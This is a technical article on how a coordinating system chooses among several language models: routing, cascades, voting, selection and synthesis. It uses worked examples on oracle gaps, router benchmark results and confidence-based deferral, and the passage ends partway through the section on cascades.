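# Deferral and routing among language models: when a coordinating model should pick one agent's answer and when it should write a new one

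## The choices open to a coordinator, and what to measure first

A large language model (LLM) is a program that answers questions by generating text. Many systems now use more than one. A developer may pay for models from three companies, run a cheap model alongside an expensive one, or ask a single model the same question ten times, but the user still expects one answer. The *coordinator* is the model or program that decides which models to call and what final answer to return. It draws on a *pool* of available models or repeated calls to one model, and each complete answer from the pool is a *candidate*.

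A system that coordinates several models needs both coverage and aggregation quality, terms used in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Coverage is the chance that at least one candidate answer is right. Aggregation quality is how well the coordinator gets from the candidates to a right final answer. Adding models tends to raise coverage, but a right candidate doesn't help if the coordinator discards it. Much of the design problem is deciding whether the coordinator should keep one existing answer or combine several into a new one.

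### Five options, in order of what the coordinator knows

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known methods by whether they combine models before, during or after the models write their answers. Methods that work during the writing mix the models' outputs word by word, so they have to reconcile different vocabularies. They also usually need the models' internal probabilities, which a coordinator that rents its models over the internet often cannot see. Setting those methods aside leaves five options.

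*Routing* means choosing a model before any model has answered. The router uses the question, and perhaps a topic tag or a record of how each model did on similar questions. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most routers as estimating each model's probability of answering correctly and sending the question to the model with the highest estimate, sometimes after subtracting a penalty for cost. The system then generates only one answer. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) treats the router as a layer separate from the models it chooses among, so a designer can replace the router without changing the models.

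A *cascade* is a chain of models, usually ordered from cheap to expensive, in which the coordinator has one answer at a time and passes the question on when that answer looks unreliable. Passing it on is a form of *deferral*, which means handing the decision on a question to another model, or adopting that model's answer unchanged. How well a cascade works depends on its deferral rule. In a common version, Chen and colleagues explain, the coordinator compares the probability of the model's top answer with a threshold and stops the chain if the probability is high enough. A threshold of 80 percent can be read as an 80 percent chance of being right only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

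A coordinator that has several answers can take a *majority vote* and return the answer that most candidates share. The *vote budget* is the number of answers it collects before counting. Counting requires answers that a program can match, such as option letters or numbers, and it ignores the reasoning behind them.

The coordinator can also look at what the candidates contain. *Selection* returns one candidate unchanged, usually using a judge or a checker to choose it. A *judge* is a model that scores or compares candidates. A *checker*, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker for a theorem, accepts or rejects a candidate by an outside standard.

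*Synthesis* has a model read several candidates and write a new answer. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) applies this to a problem from the International Physics Olympiad. For each part of the problem, the system generated four solutions independently. It then gave the model two at a time and instructed it to review both, identify any errors and construct a correct solution. Two such merges turned four solutions into two, and a third produced the final answer, for seven model calls in all. A synthesising model may still copy a candidate. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model for synthesis with the aim that it adopt a correct candidate where one exists, and otherwise repair or combine partial ideas into a solution that was not in the set.

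Routing, cascades, votes and selection all return an answer that some member of the pool produced, so none of them can be right on a question that the whole pool gets wrong. Synthesis can, but the writing model may also give a wrong answer when every candidate was right, which cannot happen with the other four methods.

Waiting for answers takes time and money, but it gives the coordinator more information. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives an exact limit on what a coordinator can gain by deciding early. It compares the best possible router for given advance information, such as the text of the question, with a hypothetical chooser that already knows which models are right. The router's gain over the best single model is between zero and the chooser's gain. It equals the chooser's gain only if the advance information determines which model to use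 as well as the graded answers would.

### Sampling, token probabilities and judges

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a score *z* for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. *Temperature*, written T, controls how even the probabilities are by making the probability of token *i* proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/T). Near T = 0, the model almost always takes the most likely token, so repeated calls give nearly the same answer. Higher temperatures give the more varied answers needed for a vote among repeated calls to one model.

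Token probabilities also provide a confidence figure with the least extra computation, because they come with the answer, but they are not always available. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. Temperature has become an unreliable control for similar reasons. Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting on Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Designers should check which settings a model supports before relying on them. If the settings are unavailable, they have to get varied answers by rephrasing prompts or using different models, and estimate confidence from agreement among repeated answers or by asking the model directly.

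Grading answers against a key is much easier for a judge than choosing among them without one. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5, with one fixed set of grading instructions, to grade free-text medical answers against the official answer key. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. A judge that picks an answer for a live user has no key, so a good grading record is no evidence that a model can select.

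### Three models and 100 questions

Before building any of this, a designer can learn a good deal from a pilot set: a sample of the questions that the system will face, with known right answers. Every model answers every question, and the designer marks each answer right or wrong. The useful step is then to count which models are right together, because three separate accuracy figures hide it. Suppose that models A, B and C answer 100 questions with this result:

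| Models that are right | Questions | Does a majority vote get them right? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50 | yes |
| A and B only | 10 | yes |
| A and C only | 8 | yes |
| B and C only | 6 | yes |
| A only | 8 | no |
| B only | 4 | no |
| C only | 4 | no |
| none | 10 | no |

Summing the rows in which each model appears, A has 50 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 76 right answers, B has 50 + 10 + 6 + 4 = 70, and C has 50 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 68. Model A is the *best single model*, the pool member with the highest average accuracy, used for every question. A coordinator that picked a model at random for each question would average 71.3 right answers, the mean of the three totals.

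The majority vote is correct on the questions in the first four rows, 50 + 10 + 8 + 6 = 74. This is better than a random pick but worse than always using A. Compared with A, the vote gains the 6 questions on which only B and C are right and loses the 8 on which only A is right.

*Oracle accuracy* is the share of questions that at least one candidate gets right, which here is 90%. A real coordinator doesn't have the marked answers an oracle would need, so 90% is an upper limit for selection, not a forecast. The 14 points between A's 76% and the oracle's 90% are the 14 questions that A gets wrong and B or C gets right (6 + 4 + 4). Shihab and colleagues state this as a general identity: the most that perfect selection can add to the best model's accuracy is the share of questions that model gets wrong and another gets right.

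The vote column assumes that when two models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer and outvote the third. If they always gave different wrong answers, the vote would split three ways on 16 questions. A coordinator that settled those splits in favour of A would gain the 8 questions that only A gets right and reach 82. The first assumption is closer to the truth for multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that models which miss a question choose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At that rate, the vote in the worked example would reach about 75, still below A's score.

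The other thing that holds the vote down is *error correlation*, the degree to which models are wrong on the same questions. If A, B and C kept their accuracies but failed independently, the expected vote would be the sum of four products:

- all three right: 0.76 × 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.362
- only A and B right: 0.76 × 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.170
- only A and C right: 0.76 × 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.155
- only B and C right: 0.24 × 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.114

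The total is 0.801, so the vote would answer about 80 questions correctly, four more than A. All three models would be wrong together on 0.24 × 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.023 of the questions, or about 2 in 100. In the table they are wrong together on 10. Comparing these two counts is the quickest test of whether a pool has the variety that voting relies on, and it needs only the accuracies and the count in the bottom row. Adding voters does not solve the problem, since *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a simple model of correlated errors, that a vote's error rate levels off above zero however many voters there are.

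### The disputed questions

A *disputed question* is one on which some candidates are right and others wrong. Of the 100 questions in the example, all three models get 50 right and all three get 10 wrong, which leaves 40 disputed. A selector that always returns one of the candidates will get the 50 right and the 10 wrong whichever it picks, so its choices affect the score only on the 40 disputed questions.

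Model A is right on 26 of the disputed questions (10 + 8 + 8), or 65 percent, so a selector improves on A's accuracy only if it picks a right answer on more than 65 percent of them. At exactly 65 percent, it scores 50 + 26 = 76, the same as A alone. At 75 percent, it scores 80. A random pick is right on 53 percent of these questions, and the vote is right on 60 percent.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) prove the general form of the rule for routers in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. If D is the share of disputed questions and L is the gap between the oracle and the best single model, a router beats the best model exactly when its error rate on disputed questions is below L/D. Here L/D is 14/40, or 35 percent, which is the 65 percent rule expressed as an error rate instead of an accuracy.

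The rule also suggests how to report results. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tests an alternative to majority voting among 16 answers. Its baselines are the majority, the single voter with the highest accuracy across all questions, and the oracle. It compares methods on the 8,099 non-trivial questions and counts those that only one method got right, 366 for the new method and 185 for the majority. An overall accuracy figure would also include questions on which no method could have made a difference.

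The baseline should be chosen with the same care. In one pool from *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the best model scored 78.8 percent, the vote 73.7 and the oracle 90.3, close to the figures in the worked example. A trained selector scored 79.7. It recovered 36 percent of the distance from the vote to the oracle, but only 0.9 of the 11.5 points between the best model and the oracle, or about 8 percent. A designer who already has the best model available should judge the selector by the second percentage.

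### The same counts for real pools

Several recent evaluations publish enough detail to repeat the calculation above. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, and Nananukul and Kejriwal compared 12 models on 3,076 medical questions. *BioEVAL* (2026) covers 359 bioengineering questions. The last column of the table below shows the results calculated from their counts.

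| Pool | All right | None right | Disputed | Best model | Majority vote | Oracle | Needed on disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50% | 10% | 40% | 76% | 74% | 90% | 65% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 31% | 2% | 67% | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% | 88% |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 47% | 3% | 49% | 88.3% | 88.0% | 96.5% | 83% |
| *BioEVAL* | 7% | 0.3% | 92% | 90.0% | 90.0% (top three models) | 99.7% | 89% |

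The vote shown does not beat the best model in any of these pools. This is common but not universal, since larger votes in *BioEVAL*, among the top five or seven models, reached 91.1 percent. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every set of three from 30 models and found that the vote beat the best member in about 10 percent of the sets, while the oracle beat the best member in all of them.

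Models can disagree on many questions even when better selection would add little. In *BioEVAL*, 92 percent of the questions are disputed, yet perfect selection could add less than 10 points to the best model's score. One weak model is enough to make a question disputed when every other model answers it correctly. Many of the disputes are therefore lopsided and easy to settle, which makes the 88 or 89 percent in the last column less daunting than it looks.

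It is, however, a reason to keep the pool small. Removing a weak model shrinks the disputed set, and the oracle loses only the questions that no other model could answer. *OrchSLM* (2026), a study of small models, found that oracle accuracy kept rising as models joined the pool, while the routed system's accuracy typically peaked at three or four models. The extra models added some right answers, but also consistent wrong ones that made the right answers harder to identify.

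The same pilot should also measure cost. Polling all 12 medical models cost 10.2 times as much as using the best one alone and was 0.3 points less accurate. The price of a near-best model is also worth looking up, since in that study one such model was 1.5 points less accurate than the best at one-seventh of the price.

### How much weight a pilot set can bear

One hundred questions are too few for a firm decision. The designer also picks A because it did best on these questions, then measures its gap to the oracle on the same ones. Shihab and colleagues show that this makes the usual confidence interval for the gap invalid, and they give a valid one. They compute exact intervals, each somewhat wider than usual, for the oracle's accuracy and every model's accuracy, then find the smallest and largest gaps those intervals allow. On 300 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the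 observed gap was 9.7 points. The ordinary 95 percent interval ran from 6.6 to 13.6, and the corrected one from 1.6 to 18.1.

In the three-model example, the corrected interval for the 14-point gap runs from zero to about 33 points, so the data do not show that a selector could gain anything. If the designer had already chosen A using other questions, an interval for 14 successes in 100 would be enough, and it would run from about 8 to 22 points. Using one part of the pilot set to choose the best model and the other to measure the gap is therefore an easy improvement. A few hundred questions are a better starting point than one hundred.

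Sampling luck is a separate problem. A model that is right half the time on a question will be marked right or wrong by chance, and the oracle gets credit for every lucky correct answer in the pool. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five versions of one model that differed only in their random seed, and took 16 answers from each version on 240 geometry problems. They counted a version as solving a problem if its success rate was at least 10 percent. The oracle then appeared to beat the best version by 11.3 points. When they shuffled the right and wrong marks among the five versions within each problem, which erases any real difference between them, the average gap was still 9.6 points. When they used half of the answers to choose the best version for each problem and the other half to score it, the gap fell to 2.0 points.

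This problem is much smaller in pools of different models. When Lu and colleagues asked nine models each question ten times and marked a model right only if most of its answers were right, oracle accuracy fell from 82.7 to 81.7 percent. The problem is greatest when the pool consists of near copies or repeated calls to one model, and there the designer should ask each pilot question several times before concluding that the pool contains specialists.

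The 10 questions in the table's bottom row, which all three models miss, are worth reading by hand. No selector can get them right, but synthesis might, so their number is the table's only evidence for writing a new answer over picking perfectly among the existing ones. The share of such questions varies greatly by task. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) gave four models seven different limits on reasoning length. All four failed at every limit on 1.1 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on 13.6 percent of those in the harder MATH-500.

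No method can resolve some of these questions. Manrique and colleagues examined the five Colombian law questions that all 15 models missed. They traced one miss to a document the models had never received, one to ambiguous wording and one to a contested legal doctrine. The right option for the other two was "both" or "none", which models tend to pass over in favour of a concrete answer. To find cases worth inspecting, Nananukul and Kejriwal took the questions that all 12 models missed and flagged those on which at least eight gave the same wrong answer. The agreement may reflect a shared misconception or an error in the answer key, and only a person who knows the subject can tell which.

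## Routing a question before any model has answered

A router has to choose a model from the question alone, but the system then generates only one answer per question, however many models are in the pool.

### From question to model

A router first converts the question into a form it can compare with earlier questions. Most routers use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The router then estimates each model's chance of answering the question correctly, usually from a set of marked questions like the pilot set in the previous section.

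Cheng and Dong (2026) explain in *LatentRouter* that each estimate has to depend on the model and the question together. If a router only added a score for the model's strength to a score for the question's difficulty, the difficulty score would be the same for every model, so the strongest model would rank first on every question and the router would never switch. Their router handles questions about images, where one model may be better at reading dense text and another at reading charts.

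The last step is to choose the model with the highest value of

score = predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much quality the designer will give up to save money. The router has to predict the cost of an answer because it depends on the answer's length, which isn't known yet. Cheng and Dong estimate the cost by regression on the costs of past answers. They apply λ only at the last step, so a designer can change λ without retraining the router.

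Suppose that a router makes these estimates for one question, with costs in US cents:

| Model | Chance of a right answer | Cost | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.698 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.812 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Large | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.860 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The large model is the best choice when the weight λ is 0.02, the medium one when it is 0.1 and the small one when it is 0.5. The designer can set λ more easily by treating 1/λ as the value of a right answer in cents. The large model costs 1.6 cents more than the medium one and adds 0.08 to the chance of being right, so it is worth calling only if a right answer is worth more than 1.6/0.08 = 20 cents. The same calculation for the medium and small models gives 2.5 cents, below which the small model is the best choice.

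On an easier question, the estimates might be 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98. A designer who values a right answer at 10 cents would send that question to the small model and the harder one to the medium model. The savings come from telling such questions apart, which is a different skill from calibration. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) imagine a cheap model that is right 90 percent of the time, an expensive one that is right 99 percent of the time at 25 times the price, and a router that cannot distinguish between questions. If the router predicts 90 percent for the cheap model on every question, it is perfectly calibrated. But it must send 89 percent of the questions to the expensive model to reach 98 percent accuracy overall, which saves only about a tenth of the cost of sending them all there.

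### Where the estimates come from

Some routers follow fixed rules instead of making an estimate. For example, a rule might send short requests to a cheap model. Rules are easy to inspect and can work alongside other methods. Vercel, a web hosting company, describes a router that applies a few explicit rules first and asks a model only when the rules don't determine where to send a request.

How complicated a request looks can be a poor guide to which model should answer it, though. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared a rule-based complexity score with an embedding router on three Gemini models at different prices. With both set to cut costs by about 58 percent, the embedding router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the rule-based router got 71. Only the embedding router did significantly better than a control that cost the same but shuffled which questions went to which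 model. LiteLLM makes both routers, so it had no obvious reason to favour either.

Other routers work directly from the marked questions. A nearest-neighbour router finds the marked questions closest to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. A clustering router sorts the marked questions into groups beforehand and sends each new question to the model with the best record in the nearest group. Neither router needs a neural network of its own, and adding a model to the pool only requires running it on the marked questions.

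A trained classifier instead learns a function that turns the embedding into a prediction for each model. These classifiers vary widely in size. Among those that *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares, GraphRouter has about 100,000 parameters, while MODEL-SAT has about 14 billion, more than any of the models it chooses among.

RouteLLM, a router from 2024, was trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. It estimates how likely a strong model's answer is to beat a weak model's, and it calls the strong model when that probability passes a threshold. Votes cover open-ended requests that have no answer key, but people may vote for a wrong answer that reads well. Like most early routers, RouteLLM chooses between only two models.

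A language model can also act as the router. The designer either prompts it to classify the request or fine-tunes it to write the name of the model to call. This adds a model call to every request, and the results can be poor. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 routing methods, including simple baselines, on how often they picked the model whose answer real users preferred. The fine-tuned language model came last at 28 percent, while always picking the largest model scored 42 percent.

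### Ten routers on the same questions

Developers had tested most of these routers on their own choice of models and questions, so their results were hard to compare. Li and colleagues built LLMRouterBench to put ten methods through the same test. It uses two pools of models. In the first, 20 small models of around 7 billion parameters answered 11,480 questions from 15 datasets. In the second, 13 flagship models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answered about 12,400 questions from ten datasets. Four datasets were used for both pools, so the benchmark covers 33 models, 21 datasets and about 390,000 marked answers. Li and colleagues trained the trainable routers on 70 percent of the questions, tested every method on the other 30 percent, and averaged the results over five random splits. The flagship models are no longer current, but the test still shows how much routers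 add to a pool of models with different strengths.

The baselines are a random pick, the best single model and an oracle that chooses the cheapest model with a right answer. A fourth, the *dataset oracle*, uses one model for each dataset, namely the one that scored highest on it. The main measure is accuracy averaged over datasets, so AIME, a mathematics competition with 60 questions, counts as much as SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual ones. Li and colleagues also calculate each router's relative gain over the random pick and over the best single model, and its shortfall from the oracle. For the flagship pool they add three measures of cost:

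- the largest relative gain in accuracy over the best single model at any setting of the router
- the largest saving at a setting that still matches the best single model's accuracy
- the average distance from the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option beats on accuracy and cost together

In the small-model pool, picking a model at random averaged 48.8 percent, while the best single model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.0 percent. Four of the five routers tested there had similar scores: GraphRouter at 70.3, EmbedLLM at 71.2, and MODEL-SAT and Avengers both at 71.9. The fifth, RouterDC, scored 61.3, which is worse than always calling Qwen3-8B. Avengers, a clustering router with 64 groups and no neural network to train, matched the 14-billion-parameter MODEL-SAT. It also depended little on embedding quality, losing less than a point when a 22.7-million-parameter embedding model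 replaced a 7-billion-parameter one.

The dataset oracle, which routes each question using only the dataset it came from, scored 73.1, higher than any of the routers. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn is therefore as coarse as telling mathematics from code. Scores on the short programming tasks in MBPP are consistent with this. Qwen3-8B solved 55 percent of them, while a coding model in the pool solved 76 percent, as did Avengers. A designer who already knows the subject of each request, for example from the page where the user typed it, could get most of this gain from a lookup table.

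The oracle for the small models scored 91.6 percent, and the best router closed only about a sixth of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the oracle. Part of the shortfall comes from questions that few models can answer. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers picked a right model 24.6 percent of the time and EmbedLLM 23.2 percent. A random pick would succeed at most 15 percent of the time, so the routers have some ability to pick a right model for these questions, but not much.

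Probably no router could close all of that gap, because the oracle's score includes lucky guesses, which no router can predict. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, no small model averaged above 60 percent, yet the oracle reached 97 percent. If 20 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Asking every model several times would remove only part of the problem, because a model may guess the same option each time.

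Li and colleagues also found that the oracle's accuracy rose quickly as the pool grew from very small to moderate, and only slightly after that. Pools of the models with the highest average accuracy consistently had a better oracle than random pools of the same size. These results agree with the previous section's advice to keep the pool small, and they suggest choosing the pool before working on the router.

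### Routing among flagship models

In the flagship pool, GPT-5 was the best single model by about five points. The table gives each method's average accuracy and the total price of its answers to the test questions.

| Method | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for every question | 66.0% | $126 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $19 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 |
| GraphRouter, most accurate setting | 67.8% | $150 |
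| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6% | $124 |
| Dataset oracle | 69.2% | $126 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | $23 |

HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, which chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, saved money but lost six to eight points of accuracy. GraphRouter gained accuracy but cost more than GPT-5 alone. Avengers-Pro, a version of the clustering router with an adjustable cost weight, had the strongest results. It improved on GPT-5's accuracy by 4 percent, or 2.6 points, and at a cheaper setting it matched GPT-5 while saving 31.7 percent. An oracle that routed every question perfectly would have been 20 points more accurate than GPT-5 at less than a fifth of the cost, because cheap models can answer so many of the questions.

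About 70 percent of Avengers-Pro's gain in accuracy over GPT-5 comes from a single dataset. On SWE-Bench, where models fix bugs in real software, GPT-5 solved 17 percent of the tasks and Avengers-Pro solved 35 percent, the same as Claude Sonnet 4. Avengers-Pro beat GPT-5 by nine points on SimpleQA and six on ArenaHard, and was slightly behind it on the other seven datasets. A single rule that sent bug fixes to Claude would have produced most of the gain.

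The commercial router in the test, OpenRouter's automatic mode, did much worse. It could not run the tool-use dataset. On the other nine datasets it averaged 49.7 percent, compared with 65.6 for GPT-5 and 55.0 for a random pick from the 13 flagship models. OpenRouter chose from its own, larger pool of models, which customers could not change, so its score reflects that pool as well as its routing. But the pool did include two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result dates from around the end of 2025 and may not describe the product today.

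### A more favourable result

Feng and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion later in 2026. They tested their LLMRouter library, which puts more than 16 routers behind one interface, on 18 open-weight models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. They report that learned routers improve on the strongest fixed-model baseline by 14.6 percent. Learned routers also performed better than always calling the largest model, which cost the most and had only mediocre accuracy.

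Much of the contrast with LLMRouterBench comes from the baseline. Feng and colleagues' fixed baselines are the smallest and largest models by parameter count, and the largest model need not be the most accurate. Similarly, the most expensive model in Li and colleagues' flagship pool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 60.8 percent. Avengers-Pro's gain is 4 percent over GPT-5 but would be 12.8 percent if Gemini 2.5 Pro were the baseline.

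EloRouter, one of the methods in LLMRouter, comes close to being the missing baseline because it ignores the question and always calls the model with the highest rating from earlier comparisons. It averaged 44.7 across seven test sets, against 45.5 for the best learned router, GraphRouter, and 38.7 for the largest model. In the test with real users, EloRouter agreed with their preferences 82.2 percent of the time. The best method, a router that took account of each user's earlier choices, reached 83.1 percent, on only eight held-out sessions.

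That average hides a success, however, because it gives a set of 27 video questions the same weight as a general set of 3,729. On the general set, GraphRouter scored 80.5, the largest model 70.3 and EloRouter 64.2, so EloRouter's pick was not the best single model there. The 14.6 percent figure also comes from this set, where RouterDC scored 80.6. Without a score for the most accurate single model, the size of any gain over it is unknown, but a ten-point lead over the largest model makes one possible.

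The tasks and the pool probably help as well. The general set mixes programming, school mathematics, reading comprehension and factual questions, whose subjects are easy to recognise, and the pool includes models with quite different strengths. Results were worse on unfamiliar material. For geometry problems, Feng and colleagues turned each diagram into a written description, unlike the questions the routers were trained on. RouterDC, which led on the general set, scored 16.4 on the geometry problems, while the smallest model in the pool scored 27.9. RouterDC's overall average of 36.3 was below both fixed baselines.

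Rankings also changed with the weight given to cost. RouterDC ranked first on the general set when only quality counted and tenth of eleven when cost had the most weight. A designer who picks a router from a published ranking should therefore test it against the best single model, using their own questions and their own value of λ.

### Routers on the market in late 2026

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had built real-time routing into GPT-5 and Hugging Face had added it to its chat service. Routers have since become a standard feature of AI gateways, which give applications access to models from many companies.

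Cloudflare, which runs a large internet delivery network, launched Auto Router on September 30, 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that evaluates each request's complexity and balances expected quality against the price of tokens. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier also scores each request's ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

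Whether the router is worth using depends on the value of a success. On average, it saves two-thirds of the price of an Opus attempt but lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. By the same arithmetic as in the three-model example, it is the better choice only if a success is worth less than about 6.7 times the price of an Opus attempt. That could easily be true for sorting support tickets, but is unlikely to be for a software fix that would take an engineer an afternoon. A buyer should also test a single model that costs about a third as much as Opus, since it might do as well as the router.

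Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, from November 2026, describes a service that chooses among more than 40 models. It first removes the models that can't handle the request, for instance because they don't accept images or the tools the request needs. It then ranks the rest by how well each is likely to answer and picks one based on whether the customer has set the mode to quality, cost or a balance of the two. Each response names the model that wrote it, so customers can keep the records they would need to evaluate the router.

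### Why long agent sessions are harder to route

An *agent* is a model that works through a task over many calls, using tools and reading their output. Microsoft points out that one task can take dozens of calls, many of them routine, such as choosing the next tool. Agents therefore seem well suited to routing, but several problems make routing them difficult.

The latest message may reveal little about the task. A user who types "yes, go ahead" could be approving a spelling correction or a change to a payment system. The router sold by TrueFoundry, another gateway company, classifies only the last user message and the last system message. InfoQ reports that practitioners have raised a similar doubt about Cloudflare's router, asking how its estimate of the stakes stays accurate over a long session.

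Letting the router read more of the conversation can improve results, but it can also raise the cost. LiteLLM tested routers on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work on the command line. When a router using GPT-4o mini as its classifier read the last three user messages instead of one, it solved 16 tasks instead of 14, but the cost rose from $12.86 to $18.58. A router using the newer GPT-5.4 mini read only one message and also solved 16, for $14.34. Claude Opus 5 alone solved 16 for $19.74. With so few tasks, the 95 percent interval for a score of 16 runs from about 53 to 92 percent, so equal scores are weak evidence that the router is as good as Opus.

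The accumulated history also limits which models the router can use. Lo's *Auto-Router* gives the example of a trivial question asked 300,000 tokens into a coding session. A small model could answer the question but can't take in the session that comes with it.

Even when a cheaper model can take the history, switching to it may cost more. Providers often store the processed form of a conversation, called a *prompt cache*, and charge less when the same model reads that text again. Suppose a session has reached 200,000 tokens, a large model costs $5 per million input tokens with a 90 percent discount for cached text, and a small model costs $1 per million. Reading the history costs 10 cents with the large model and 20 cents with the small one, which has nothing cached. Microsoft's router therefore keeps a conversation on its current model while the cache is likely to be available and the model's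 estimated quality remains comparable to that of the alternatives.

Difficult sessions also tend to be long, which shrinks the savings. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that a router sending 2 percent of requests to a model 25 times as expensive should cut the bill by a factor of about 17. If those requests use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the factor falls to about 1.5, because the few hard requests then make up most of the bill and still go to the expensive model.

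Training a router is also harder for sessions than for single questions. For single questions, a developer can run every model on every question and record which ones succeed. In a session, each choice of model changes what the next call will contain. Three models and 30 calls allow about 200 trillion sequences, and often the only feedback is whether the task succeeded at the end. A simple way around this is to choose one model when the session starts and keep it throughout. The developer can then treat the whole session as one question and train the router on finished tasks. However, this gives up sending routine steps to a cheaper model, which was the reason to route an agent's calls.

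## Passing a question on when confidence is low

A cascade keeps the cheap model's answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold and calls a stronger model otherwise. The coordinator has more information than a router does, but it pays for the cheap model's answer even when it doesn't use it.

### A two-model example

Cascades are older than LLMs. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of the Viola-Jones face detector, which used a series of increasingly complex classifiers to quickly rule out parts of an image without faces. FrugalGPT applied the idea to commercial LLMs in 2023, searching for a good chain of models from a pool and good thresholds for passing a question on.

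Suppose that a cheap model costs 1 unit per question and is right 70 percent of the time, while a strong model costs 10 units and is right 85 percent of the time. The coordinator defers the 30 percent of questions on which the cheap model is least confident. Every question costs 1 unit and 30 percent of them cost another 10, so the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. If the cheap model is right on 88 percent of the questions it keeps and the strong model on 70 percent of those it receives, the accuracy is

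0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.826

Deferring a random 30 percent of questions would give 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.745, so using the confidence score adds about eight points. A router that picked a model at random would do slightly better than random deferral, because it wouldn't run both models on the same question. With 4 units, it could send a third of the questions to the strong model and reach 75 percent.

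These figures also determine how each model would have done on the other's questions:

| Questions | Share | Cheap model right | Strong model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 70% | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| Deferred | 30% | 28% | 70% | 42 points |

Using the strong model for every question would raise accuracy from 82.6 to 85 percent but cost 10 units per question instead of 4. At these prices, the cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone if it defers less than 90 percent of the questions. If the cheap model cost 5 units, the limit would be 50 percent.

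### The ideal rule, and when confidence falls short of it

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible deferral rule for two models. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the cheap and strong models answer a given question correctly, and let c be the price of the strong model's answer, expressed as an amount of accuracy. Keeping the cheap answer gives an expected error of 1 − p₁. Deferring gives an expected error of 1 − p₂ and adds the price c. The coordinator should therefore defer when

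p₂ − p₁ > c

Like a router's cost weight, c depends on the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 50 units, a 10-unit call has to raise the chance of being right by at least 0.2. In the example, deferring the less confident group easily meets that standard on average, but deferring the rest would not. A wrong decision about whether to defer loses the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so mistakes on borderline questions do little harm.

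The difficulty is that the coordinator doesn't know p₂ without paying for the strong model. A confidence threshold ignores p₂ and defers the questions with the lowest p₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this matches the ideal rule if ranking questions by p₁ puts them in the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. That condition holds if the strong model is equally likely to be right on every question. It can fail when both models struggle with the same questions, as in this example:

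| Type of question | Cheap model right | Strong model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Demanding | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Very hard | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

A confidence threshold defers the very hard questions first, although a strong call gains seven times as much on the demanding ones.

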